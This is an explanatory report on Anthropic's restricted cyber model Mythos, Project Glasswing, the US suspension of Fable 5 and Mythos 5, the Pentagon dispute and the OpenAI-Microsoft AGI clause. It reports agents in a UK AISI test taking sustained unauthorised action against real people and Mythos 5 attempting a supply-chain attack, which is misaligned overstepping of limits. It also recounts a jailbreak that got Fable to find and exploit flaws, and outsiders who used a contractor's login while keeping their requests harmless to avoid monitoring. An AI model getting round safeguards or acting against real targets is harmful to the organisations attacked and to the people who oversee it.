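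The eleven outside launch partners were seven large technology companies (Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support *open-source* software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

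### What defenders gained

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has given the clearest account of a benefit. Its engineers had used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find and fix 22 security bugs in one version of Firefox. With an early version of Mythos Preview, they found and fixed 271 in another version, which they released two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla judges the model to be as capable as the world's best security researchers, but says it found no bugs that they couldn't have found.

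Mozilla concludes that defenders can now win. An attacker needs only one flaw, and until now could have experts spend months looking for one that the defenders' tools had missed. If a machine can cheaply find every flaw a person can, the defenders can find them all first. This works only if the number of flaws is finite and people still understand the code. Mozilla warns that AI-written software could become too complicated for people to understand.

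Other partners reported gains too. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded. The count was 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May.

Mythos may not account for all of this increase. Epoch points out that Glasswing paid for a lot of searching, and that older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI scanners. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms.

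The evidence of an advance in writing exploits is stronger. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure this skill, and placed Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13. This supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, since the ability to exploit known flaws is particularly useful to attackers. The skill also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

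### The group that got in on the first day

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that members of a private channel on Discord, a chat service, had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group used that person's credentials and guessed the model's web address with the help of information from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the Mercor breach began with a compromised open-source tool.

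The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration, which is good evidence that it could use the model. Most of the other details come from a single unnamed source, including the date of first access and the claims that the group did no hacking and could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) relays in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group still had access when Bloomberg published, which would mean it had kept access for two weeks.

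Anthropic told CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that it was looking into a report of unauthorised access through one of its suppliers' systems. It said it had found no breach beyond that supplier and no damage to its own systems. In that statement, Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied the rest of the source's story.

The group reportedly used the model for harmless jobs such as building simple websites, partly to avoid attention. Monitoring only for dangerous requests would miss such users. To catch them, a lab has to check who is using each account, and here the account apparently belonged to a contractor with a legitimate reason to use Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes the episode as a failure of the supplier's security as much as of Anthropic's control over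 its model, though Anthropic chose its suppliers and decided what their credentials could access.

David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If 2,000 people can use a model and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 86 per cent. Adding partners helps more defenders but also increases this risk.

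### Using a model without having its weights

Nobody has reported that the group stole Mythos Preview's weights. Its members could send requests to the model, but the model stayed on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Anthropic could therefore record the requests and cut the group off, which it couldn't do to someone who had stolen the weights. Lindner inferred from the Discord group's success that China must already have breached Mythos. He offered no evidence, and a contractor's login gives much less access than a copy of the weights.

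When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it cited a RAND report that sorts defences against the theft of model weights into five security levels. Each level describes the attackers that a lab at that level could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers the lab could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
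| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers |

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers criminal groups, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. It is close to RAND's third security level but weaker against insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND levels for models with particular dangerous capabilities, but these recommendations are goals and don't show what the company has achieved. In July, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of stored secrets inside the company, and a skilled human intruder might have done the same. RAND considers its fifth level unachievable for now, so the labs can't promise to keep a model like Mythos from a determined state.

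### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

A software flaw becomes less dangerous only after someone confirms that it is real and privately tells the software's maintainers, the maintainers write a *patch* (a corrected piece of code), and users install it. By convention, a finder keeps a new flaw secret for about 90 days to allow time for this.

AI has sped up the first step far more than the others. By May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos and recorded 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated as serious. Anthropic and six outside firms checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that over 90 per cent were real, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. But the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that Anthropic had told maintainers about only 1,596 flaws by 22 May, and that it could confirm patches for 97.

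The gap has since widened. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's public ledger in early November. Anthropic had marked 217 of the 37,966 findings listed there (0.6 per cent) as fixed. Since the start of September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings, about 200 a day, and 15 fixes.

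These figures make Glasswing look worse than it was. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only the flaws Anthropic reports to open-source projects, and leaves out those that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Mozilla made 271 repairs in one version of Firefox, more than the 217 on the entire ledger.

Still, the backlog in open-source software is real. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and the blogger eido-askayo (2026) relays in *Project Glasswing Update* that several asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that its security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to receive about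 nine security messages a month and now gets about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

Some of this work achieves nothing. VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, while Anthropic claims that 94 per cent of the findings reviewers have checked on its ledger are real. Part of the difference may be that a bug can be real without helping an attacker. The security expert Bruce Schneier finds the low number of patches suspicious and objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust it without releasing the details (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier, 2026).

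The following timeline uses invented numbers to show how much depends on the maintainers. In both cases, a Glasswing partner finds a flaw on day 0 and attackers get a model as good as Mythos on day 45. Once a patch exists, half of the remaining vulnerable machines install it every 30 days.

| Day | Maintainer with time to spare | Overloaded maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The partner finds the flaw | The partner finds the flaw |
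| 10 | The partner confirms and reports it | The partner confirms and reports it |
| 24 | The maintainer releases a patch | The report waits in a queue |
| 27 | Attackers study the patch and write an exploit; 93% of machines are still exposed | Attackers have no patch to study |
| 45 | 62% are still exposed | Attackers find the flaw with their own model; all machines are exposed |
| 100 | 17% are still exposed | The maintainer releases a patch; all machines are still exposed |

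The overloaded maintainer wastes the head start, and attackers then have 55 days in which nobody can install a patch. The other maintainer patches the flaw during the head start, but the patch shows attackers where the flaw was. They can exploit it on day 27, before they have their own Mythos, if they or a weaker model can work out what changed. Faster patching therefore does little good unless users install the patches quickly.

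### How long Anthropic was ahead

Anthropic's lead looks very short on a 32-step simulated network attack that UK AISI has also used to test open-weight models. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in May. By July, the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed it in 1 of 10 attempts.

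But the April result came from an early version of Mythos Preview. The version the partners received was stronger, and in May UK AISI found that a newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the early version. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version is better at this attack, since a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent could plausibly succeed three times. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no other model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. Together with Epoch's results, this suggests that the partners kept an advantage in writing exploits for more than a month. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

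UK AISI also started the models inside the undefended networks. The results therefore show a threat to small, poorly protected organisations, which are also the least likely to have early access to a model like Mythos.

Attacks of this kind may soon be affordable. UK AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens. An attempt that used all 100 million would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at the prices Anthropic set for partners who had used up their free credit, depending on the share of tokens the model read rather than wrote. With three in ten attempts succeeding, an attacker would pay roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per completed attack.

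The models did better the more tokens they used. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, reports the writer Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. If so, a head start gives defenders only a temporary advantage. But if the flaws are finite, as Mozilla says, a thorough early search could leave attackers with much less to find. Which view is right may depend on the software, since a program that rarely changes will run out of flaws sooner than one that gains new code every day.

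### Selling the model but locking the dangerous part

OpenAI restricted its own cyber models in a similar way. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* notes that OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for selected users about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos. OpenAI went further towards a general release with GPT-6 Astra, which reached the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. OpenAI plans to widen that group through a programme called Daybreak.

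This lets millions of people use Astra for ordinary work, whereas Anthropic's approach in April also denied the public Mythos's harmless uses. But Astra still has the dangerous skills, and only its safeguards keep the public from using them. A jailbreak could give a member of the public the capabilities that OpenAI reserves for its testers. Outsiders had to gain access to Mythos before they could misuse it, but gaining access turned out not to be very hard.

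Anthropic has since moved towards tiered access as well. In June it released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, but a US government directive later suspended access to it. In October it opened three tiers for security professionals, who can apply for the one that suits their work and use Anthropic's most capable models with fewer blocked requests. Glasswing members move into the tier called Specialized Access.

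Vetting users doesn't ensure that the model stays within its instructions. UK AISI, among the most trustworthy customers a lab could have, disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a *supply-chain attack* (tampering with software that others will install). Even trusted users therefore need secure test systems.

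### Who gets the head start

Anthropic can defend its choice of partners by pointing to how many people depend on them. It estimated that, for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A repair to Firefox or Linux also protects everyone who installs it. Mozilla released its 271 repairs before UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had matched the early Mythos on the simulated attack, so even a head start of a few weeks can be enough for a well-staffed company to make repairs.

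But Anthropic also wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its roughly 200 partners were at most 0.1 per cent of that number. Repairing Firefox does not fix a hospital's own specialised software, and Lindner expects smaller companies to suffer most from AI-assisted attacks.

Anthropic, a private company, also decided whose access mattered most. It never published a full list of the recipients, according to Tech Brew. In April, the National Security Agency had access, but CISA, the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, did not. A government could have chosen badly too, but people outside it could have held it to account for leaving out its own cybersecurity agency.

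Publishing the model in April would not have solved this, because attackers would have got it on the same day as the hospitals. For flaws in widely used software, a head start of weeks is clearly better than none, even if a few outsiders get in, provided they don't use the model to attack anyone. The case for admitting many more defenders is stronger for organisations that have their own code and staff who can repair it. For open-source projects, more people searching for flaws could just lengthen the queue of flaws waiting to be fixed.

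Anthropic's spending in April reflected its early focus on finding flaws. The $100 million in free use was 25 times the $4 million it donated to open-source groups. The model can also write patches, and many partners now use it for that, but a maintainer still has to check that each patch works and doesn't break anything else. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. In July, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate repairs. Anthropic recorded 15 more fixes in its ledger in the two months to early November.

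## Governments that overrule a lab

In April 2026 Anthropic decided for itself who could use Mythos Preview. In June the US government, which thought the company too lax, overruled it about that model's successor, and within hours Anthropic had cut off every customer worldwide. By then Anthropic was already in court against the Defense Department, which wanted to use Claude in ways the company refused to allow. The government thought Anthropic too strict in that dispute.

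### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable with the government, which approved its deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

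Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to make Fable identify flaws in software. In one case Fable also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser, says officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that he described the jailbreak as giving users the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which turned up a few minor, known flaws.

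On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without a government licence, whether they were inside or outside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the American organisations that were using Mythos to find flaws in their own software. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it would obey but that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people.

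### Does using a model count as exporting it?

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Lutnick used an *"is informed" letter*, which notifies one company in confidence that it now needs a licence. Such letters take effect at once and require no public consultation. The department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

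Officials feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, but Lutnick's order covered nearly every foreigner, so even a Canadian hospital would have needed a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation he cited concerns military intelligence users from specific countries.

It is also doubtful that a customer who uses a closed model receives an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a *deemed export*. But someone who uses Fable never receives the weights. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

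The government could answer that selling a model's answers gives away part of the technology, because customers can use them to train other models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic had helped make this argument plausible by warning how much Chinese labs learn from Claude. Harvard Law Review replies that under the rules, deemed exports exclude the version of ordinary software that a computer runs, even though an engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it.

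Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks the rules fit the weights well and might also cover particular answers, such as ones that would help someone build a cyberattack. He is less sure that they cover all foreign use of a model. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

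### How the suspension ended

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions, and four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions. According to the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), they asked whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all by the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access.

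On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

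Anthropic's own tests suggest that the order prevented little harm. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws as Fable, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

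Officials could not have known all this on 12 June. A credible company had reported that someone had bypassed the safeguards of a very capable model within days of its release, and officials had reason to find out how much further the technique went. A halt of a few days for that purpose would be easy to defend, but a worldwide ban without a published standard is harder to justify because the company can't know what it has to prove. Some European lawmakers responded by calling for AI that the US government can't switch off.

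### The Pentagon and the two forbidden uses

The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and declared it a supply chain risk. An article on longform.social dates Hegseth's formal designation to 3 March. The label keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts and requires defence contractors to stop using Claude in their military work.

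Hegseth relied on two separate statutes, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts, which came to opposite conclusions.

| Date in 2026 | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin blocks the first designation for the time being | – |
| 8 April | – | Three judges decline to suspend the second designation |
| August | Lin rules against the government | – |
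| 25 September | – | The same judges uphold the second designation, 2–1 |

Lin accepted that the government could stop buying from Anthropic. But she found that it was punishing the company for criticising the government's position in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. She also thought the department had failed to show that a company that insists on limits might later sabotage its product.

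The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but was applying a different law, which didn't require the government to show that Anthropic had a bad motive. The case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic acknowledges that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department therefore reasonably feared the company might alter Claude to refuse work the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

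The court's majority has a practical worry that nobody can read a model's weights and list everything it will refuse to do, and that an officer who depends on the model can't stop mid-operation to negotiate with the supplier. But every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could apply to any of them. It also gives labs a reason to say less about their restrictions, since the court used Anthropic's openness about its own as evidence.

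The government's conduct makes the danger look less urgent. In May its lawyers argued that the military couldn't rely on Anthropic because the company might "pull the plug", while other officials were working out how to adopt Mythos, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had access to Mythos Preview in April.

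The September ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems but does not bar the rest of the federal government from using it. Lin's decision also remained in force. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

### A voluntary review that is hard to refuse

Ten days before the Fable order, Trump had signed an executive order under which labs may show the government their most capable models early. An earlier draft provided for 90 days of testing, but the White House scrapped it in May after an internal fight, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out these steps:

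1. The government develops classified tests of a model's hacking ability.
2. The head of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early.

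One section of the order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model. But the order does not change other laws, and on 12 June Lutnick used one to require a licence. The White House had said in a social media post, quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, that overseeing AI models would be "government overreach" with "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

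On 4 August officials went through the resulting framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. The White House said it had finished the document by the 1 August deadline, but *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the text under discussion as a draft and reports that there were no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology. Secrecy also puts newcomers at a disadvantage because, as Semafor notes in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, a company the officials hadn't briefed might have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

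Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, because a lab that declines risks closer scrutiny and damage to its reputation. OpenAI's behaviour that summer supports this view. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to approved partners and delayed the public launch until 9 July, although Sam Altman said the process wasn't "quite" what the company considered optimal. No law required OpenAI to comply, but it had just seen its main rival lose its two best models for refusing a request, if Sacks's account is right.

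The review could still be useful, because government testers have intelligence about foreign hackers that a lab lacks, and 30 days is long enough to find some faults. Thirty days is also a third of a three-month lead, so the delay would matter to a lab whose model was otherwise ready. But without a published decision, the public can't tell whether the testers found a model safe or treated one company more leniently than another. The White House Accord of September is also voluntary.

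### The labs ask for binding rules

Dario Amodei had asked for a government power to stop releases shortly before Lutnick used one against him. In a June essay, he proposed that outsiders assess frontier models and that the government have the power "to block or deter deployment" of any model that posed unacceptable risks. He also wanted safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". OpenAI took a similar position in a policy blueprint, writing that voluntary commitments are not enough.

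Amodei's proposal differs from the June order mainly in procedure. Under his plan, an outside assessor would have examined the jailbreak before the government acted, and the company would have known which standard its model had to meet. If Anthropic's later tests are sound, an assessor who compared Fable with other models would probably have let it stay on the market. In November, Amodei offered more detailed principles for a federal law.

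Some members of Congress also wanted the government to have an emergency power over AI. In July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Lieu had earlier signed the letter questioning the Fable order. These positions are consistent, since he could support an emergency power and still object to how officials improvised one.

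The labs have selfish reasons to want such a law. Clear rules would protect them from another letter late on a Friday afternoon, and their rivals would bear the same burden. The largest labs would also strongly influence the tests. Anthropic is drafting the scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It has also offered staff and "a significant compute allocation" to the government for testing, and a regulator that relies on a company's computers may hesitate to rule against that company.

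The standard Anthropic applied to Fable also suits the industry. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak mattered little because other models could do the same things. That is a fair objection to singling out one product, but as a general rule it has the same weakness as DeepSeek's release tiers. A good statute would therefore need to let the authorities act against a whole group of models at once.

### Who should have the last word?

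The public doesn't elect Anthropic's directors. Legislators and courts should decide whether soldiers may use autonomous weapons and how far the state may watch its citizens, because they answer to the public in ways a company doesn't. If a handful of firms supplied all the most capable AI and each attached its own conditions, those firms would be making defence policy through their contracts. An executive who refuses a use on principle may also be succeeded by someone who refuses uses for financial reasons.

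This argument is strongest where the law has settled the question. A limit of "all lawful purposes" can permit uses that are lawful only because legislators never imagined them. For example, the state could not read millions of people's messages when each one needed a human reader. A capable model removes that obstacle without any vote in Congress. In such cases, a supplier's refusal can give legislators time to decide, but only if other suppliers refuse too.

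A company that declines a contract isn't overruling the government either, because officials can hire a rival or run an open-weight model on their own machines. Under Lin's distinction, the government is free to switch suppliers but not to punish one for speaking out.

The two disputes also show why critics fear giving officials more power. A federal judge found that Hegseth's department had retaliated against a company for its criticism. When Commerce then acted against the same company, Hegseth celebrated, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. That looks like favouritism, although OpenAI's delayed launch of GPT-5.6 suggests officials were worried about more than one lab. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials are acting on a security concern or a grudge.

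Governments have a stronger case for stopping a lab from releasing a model than for forcing it to provide one for a particular use. If officials wrongly suspend a model, customers lose some useful work and the company loses money, but work and sales can resume when the order ends. Officials who wrongly obtain a system for mass surveillance may be reluctant to give it up, and the people they have already watched with it can't recover their privacy. A stop order still needs a deadline and a right of appeal, because a long suspension can ruin a company or leave defenders without their tools.

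### What Anthropic kept and what it lost

In June, Anthropic lost control over who could use Mythos 5 and Fable. Nobody could use Mythos 5 for two weeks, and when it came back, the government decided which organisations could use it. Anthropic regained the right to sell Fable worldwide only after making promises about future models, and Lutnick kept the option of stopping sales again.

Anthropic kept control over which uses of Claude it would permit. Neither court ordered it to remove a restriction or to supply a version of Claude without one, and the weights stayed on computers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. Because it kept its two limits, Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business, and Claude became harder to sell to any company that does military work. Anthropic also had no control over what the armed forces might do with other companies' models.

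The government could act so quickly because Anthropic runs a closed service. An official with authority over the company can make it cut off every user, and the Commerce Department did this worldwide in an evening with one letter. Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws when Anthropic tested it, but the department could not have cut off its users this way because it belongs to a Chinese company's line of downloadable models.

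## Who decides whether AGI has been reached

A rule that takes effect when someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to apply than one that names specific models, because somebody must first decide that AGI exists. In June 2026 the Commerce Department named the two models it wanted to restrict, so Anthropic knew at once what to switch off. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, by contrast, included an AGI rule for almost seven years, and a great deal of money came to depend on it. In October 2025 the companies gave outside experts a role in deciding whether AGI had been reached. Six months later they rewrote the deal so that the main payments no longer depended on AGI.

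### What Microsoft stood to lose

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the arrangement through the companies' later announcements. Microsoft could sell products based on OpenAI's models, but its commercial rights to the technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, presumably because OpenAI didn't want one investor to own a system that might transform the economy.

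The charter's wording is too loose for a contract. "Most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages, and the system might have to beat an average worker or the best one. The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly used a profit threshold instead. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This account comes from a December 2024 report in The Information, which described documents about the agreement and which Willison quotes second-hand.

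Profit is easier to check than the charter's definition, but it depends on prices, competitors and computing costs as well as on how capable the system is. A popular system might therefore pass the test while a more capable one in a crowded market never does. The test makes more sense as protection for investors, since Microsoft couldn't lose its rights until OpenAI was able to pay what it owed. But deciding whether a system is "able to generate" the profit requires a forecast, and accountants could disagree about it.

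Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025). Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced that month, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. The table compares those terms with the ones Microsoft (2026) announced in April.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
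| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Developers' access to OpenAI's models | Only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI | Through any cloud |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

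Under the October terms, OpenAI stood to gain if the panel confirmed AGI early, while Microsoft benefited from delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI took in $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft a tenth of it. Each year earlier that the panel confirmed AGI would save OpenAI $5 billion. Microsoft would lose that sum and recover only about $1.35 billion of it, on paper, through its stake of roughly 27 per cent in OpenAI. It would also lose its rights to OpenAI's research methods, which included models meant only for internal use.

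The panel protected Microsoft from a false declaration of AGI, but it would have had nothing to verify if OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it. This fault was minor because the contract rewarded OpenAI for making a declaration, but it would be serious in a law that attached burdensome safety duties to AGI, since the company would then gain by not making one.

OpenAI didn't say in its announcement who would choose the experts or what definition they would use. In February 2026 the two companies said the definition in the contract was unchanged. If that definition was still the reported profit test, the experts would have had to judge OpenAI's business prospects.

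Microsoft's April announcement doesn't mention AGI. OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone. The companies didn't explain what happened to the panel or to Microsoft's rights to research methods. But Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger.

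### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

By then, Brockman could use the term AGI without starting a dispute over Microsoft's rights. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, Axios reported. Three days later, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on Nvidia's chips. In the same post, Huang promised 400,000 more chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

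Huang had already said in March that AGI was here. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered "I think it's now" and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable (Fortune, 2026). An AI that launched one product that succeeded briefly could pass that test and still be unable to do most office jobs.

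Whether Astra counts as AGI also depends on which of the more careful definitions is used. The charter's definition is economic, and the best evidence for applying it comes from tests of paid work. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, up from 18.1 per cent for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI lists under computer use, Astra scored 59.3 per cent. OpenAI gives no human scores for comparison, so these results can't show that Astra outperforms people at most work. They suggest that it doesn't, unless people also do badly on the same tasks.

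Much paid work is also physical, and a model can't do it without a robot. Fortune's 2025 account of OpenAI's definition refers to "cognitive tasks", a phrase that doesn't appear in the charter. Adding the word "cognitive" excludes much of the work that builders, nurses and cooks do, which makes the definition far easier to meet.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of grades instead of a single threshold for AGI. On their scale, a general system is "Emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person, and "Competent" if it at least matches the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. "Expert" means the 90th percentile of skilled adults, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone.

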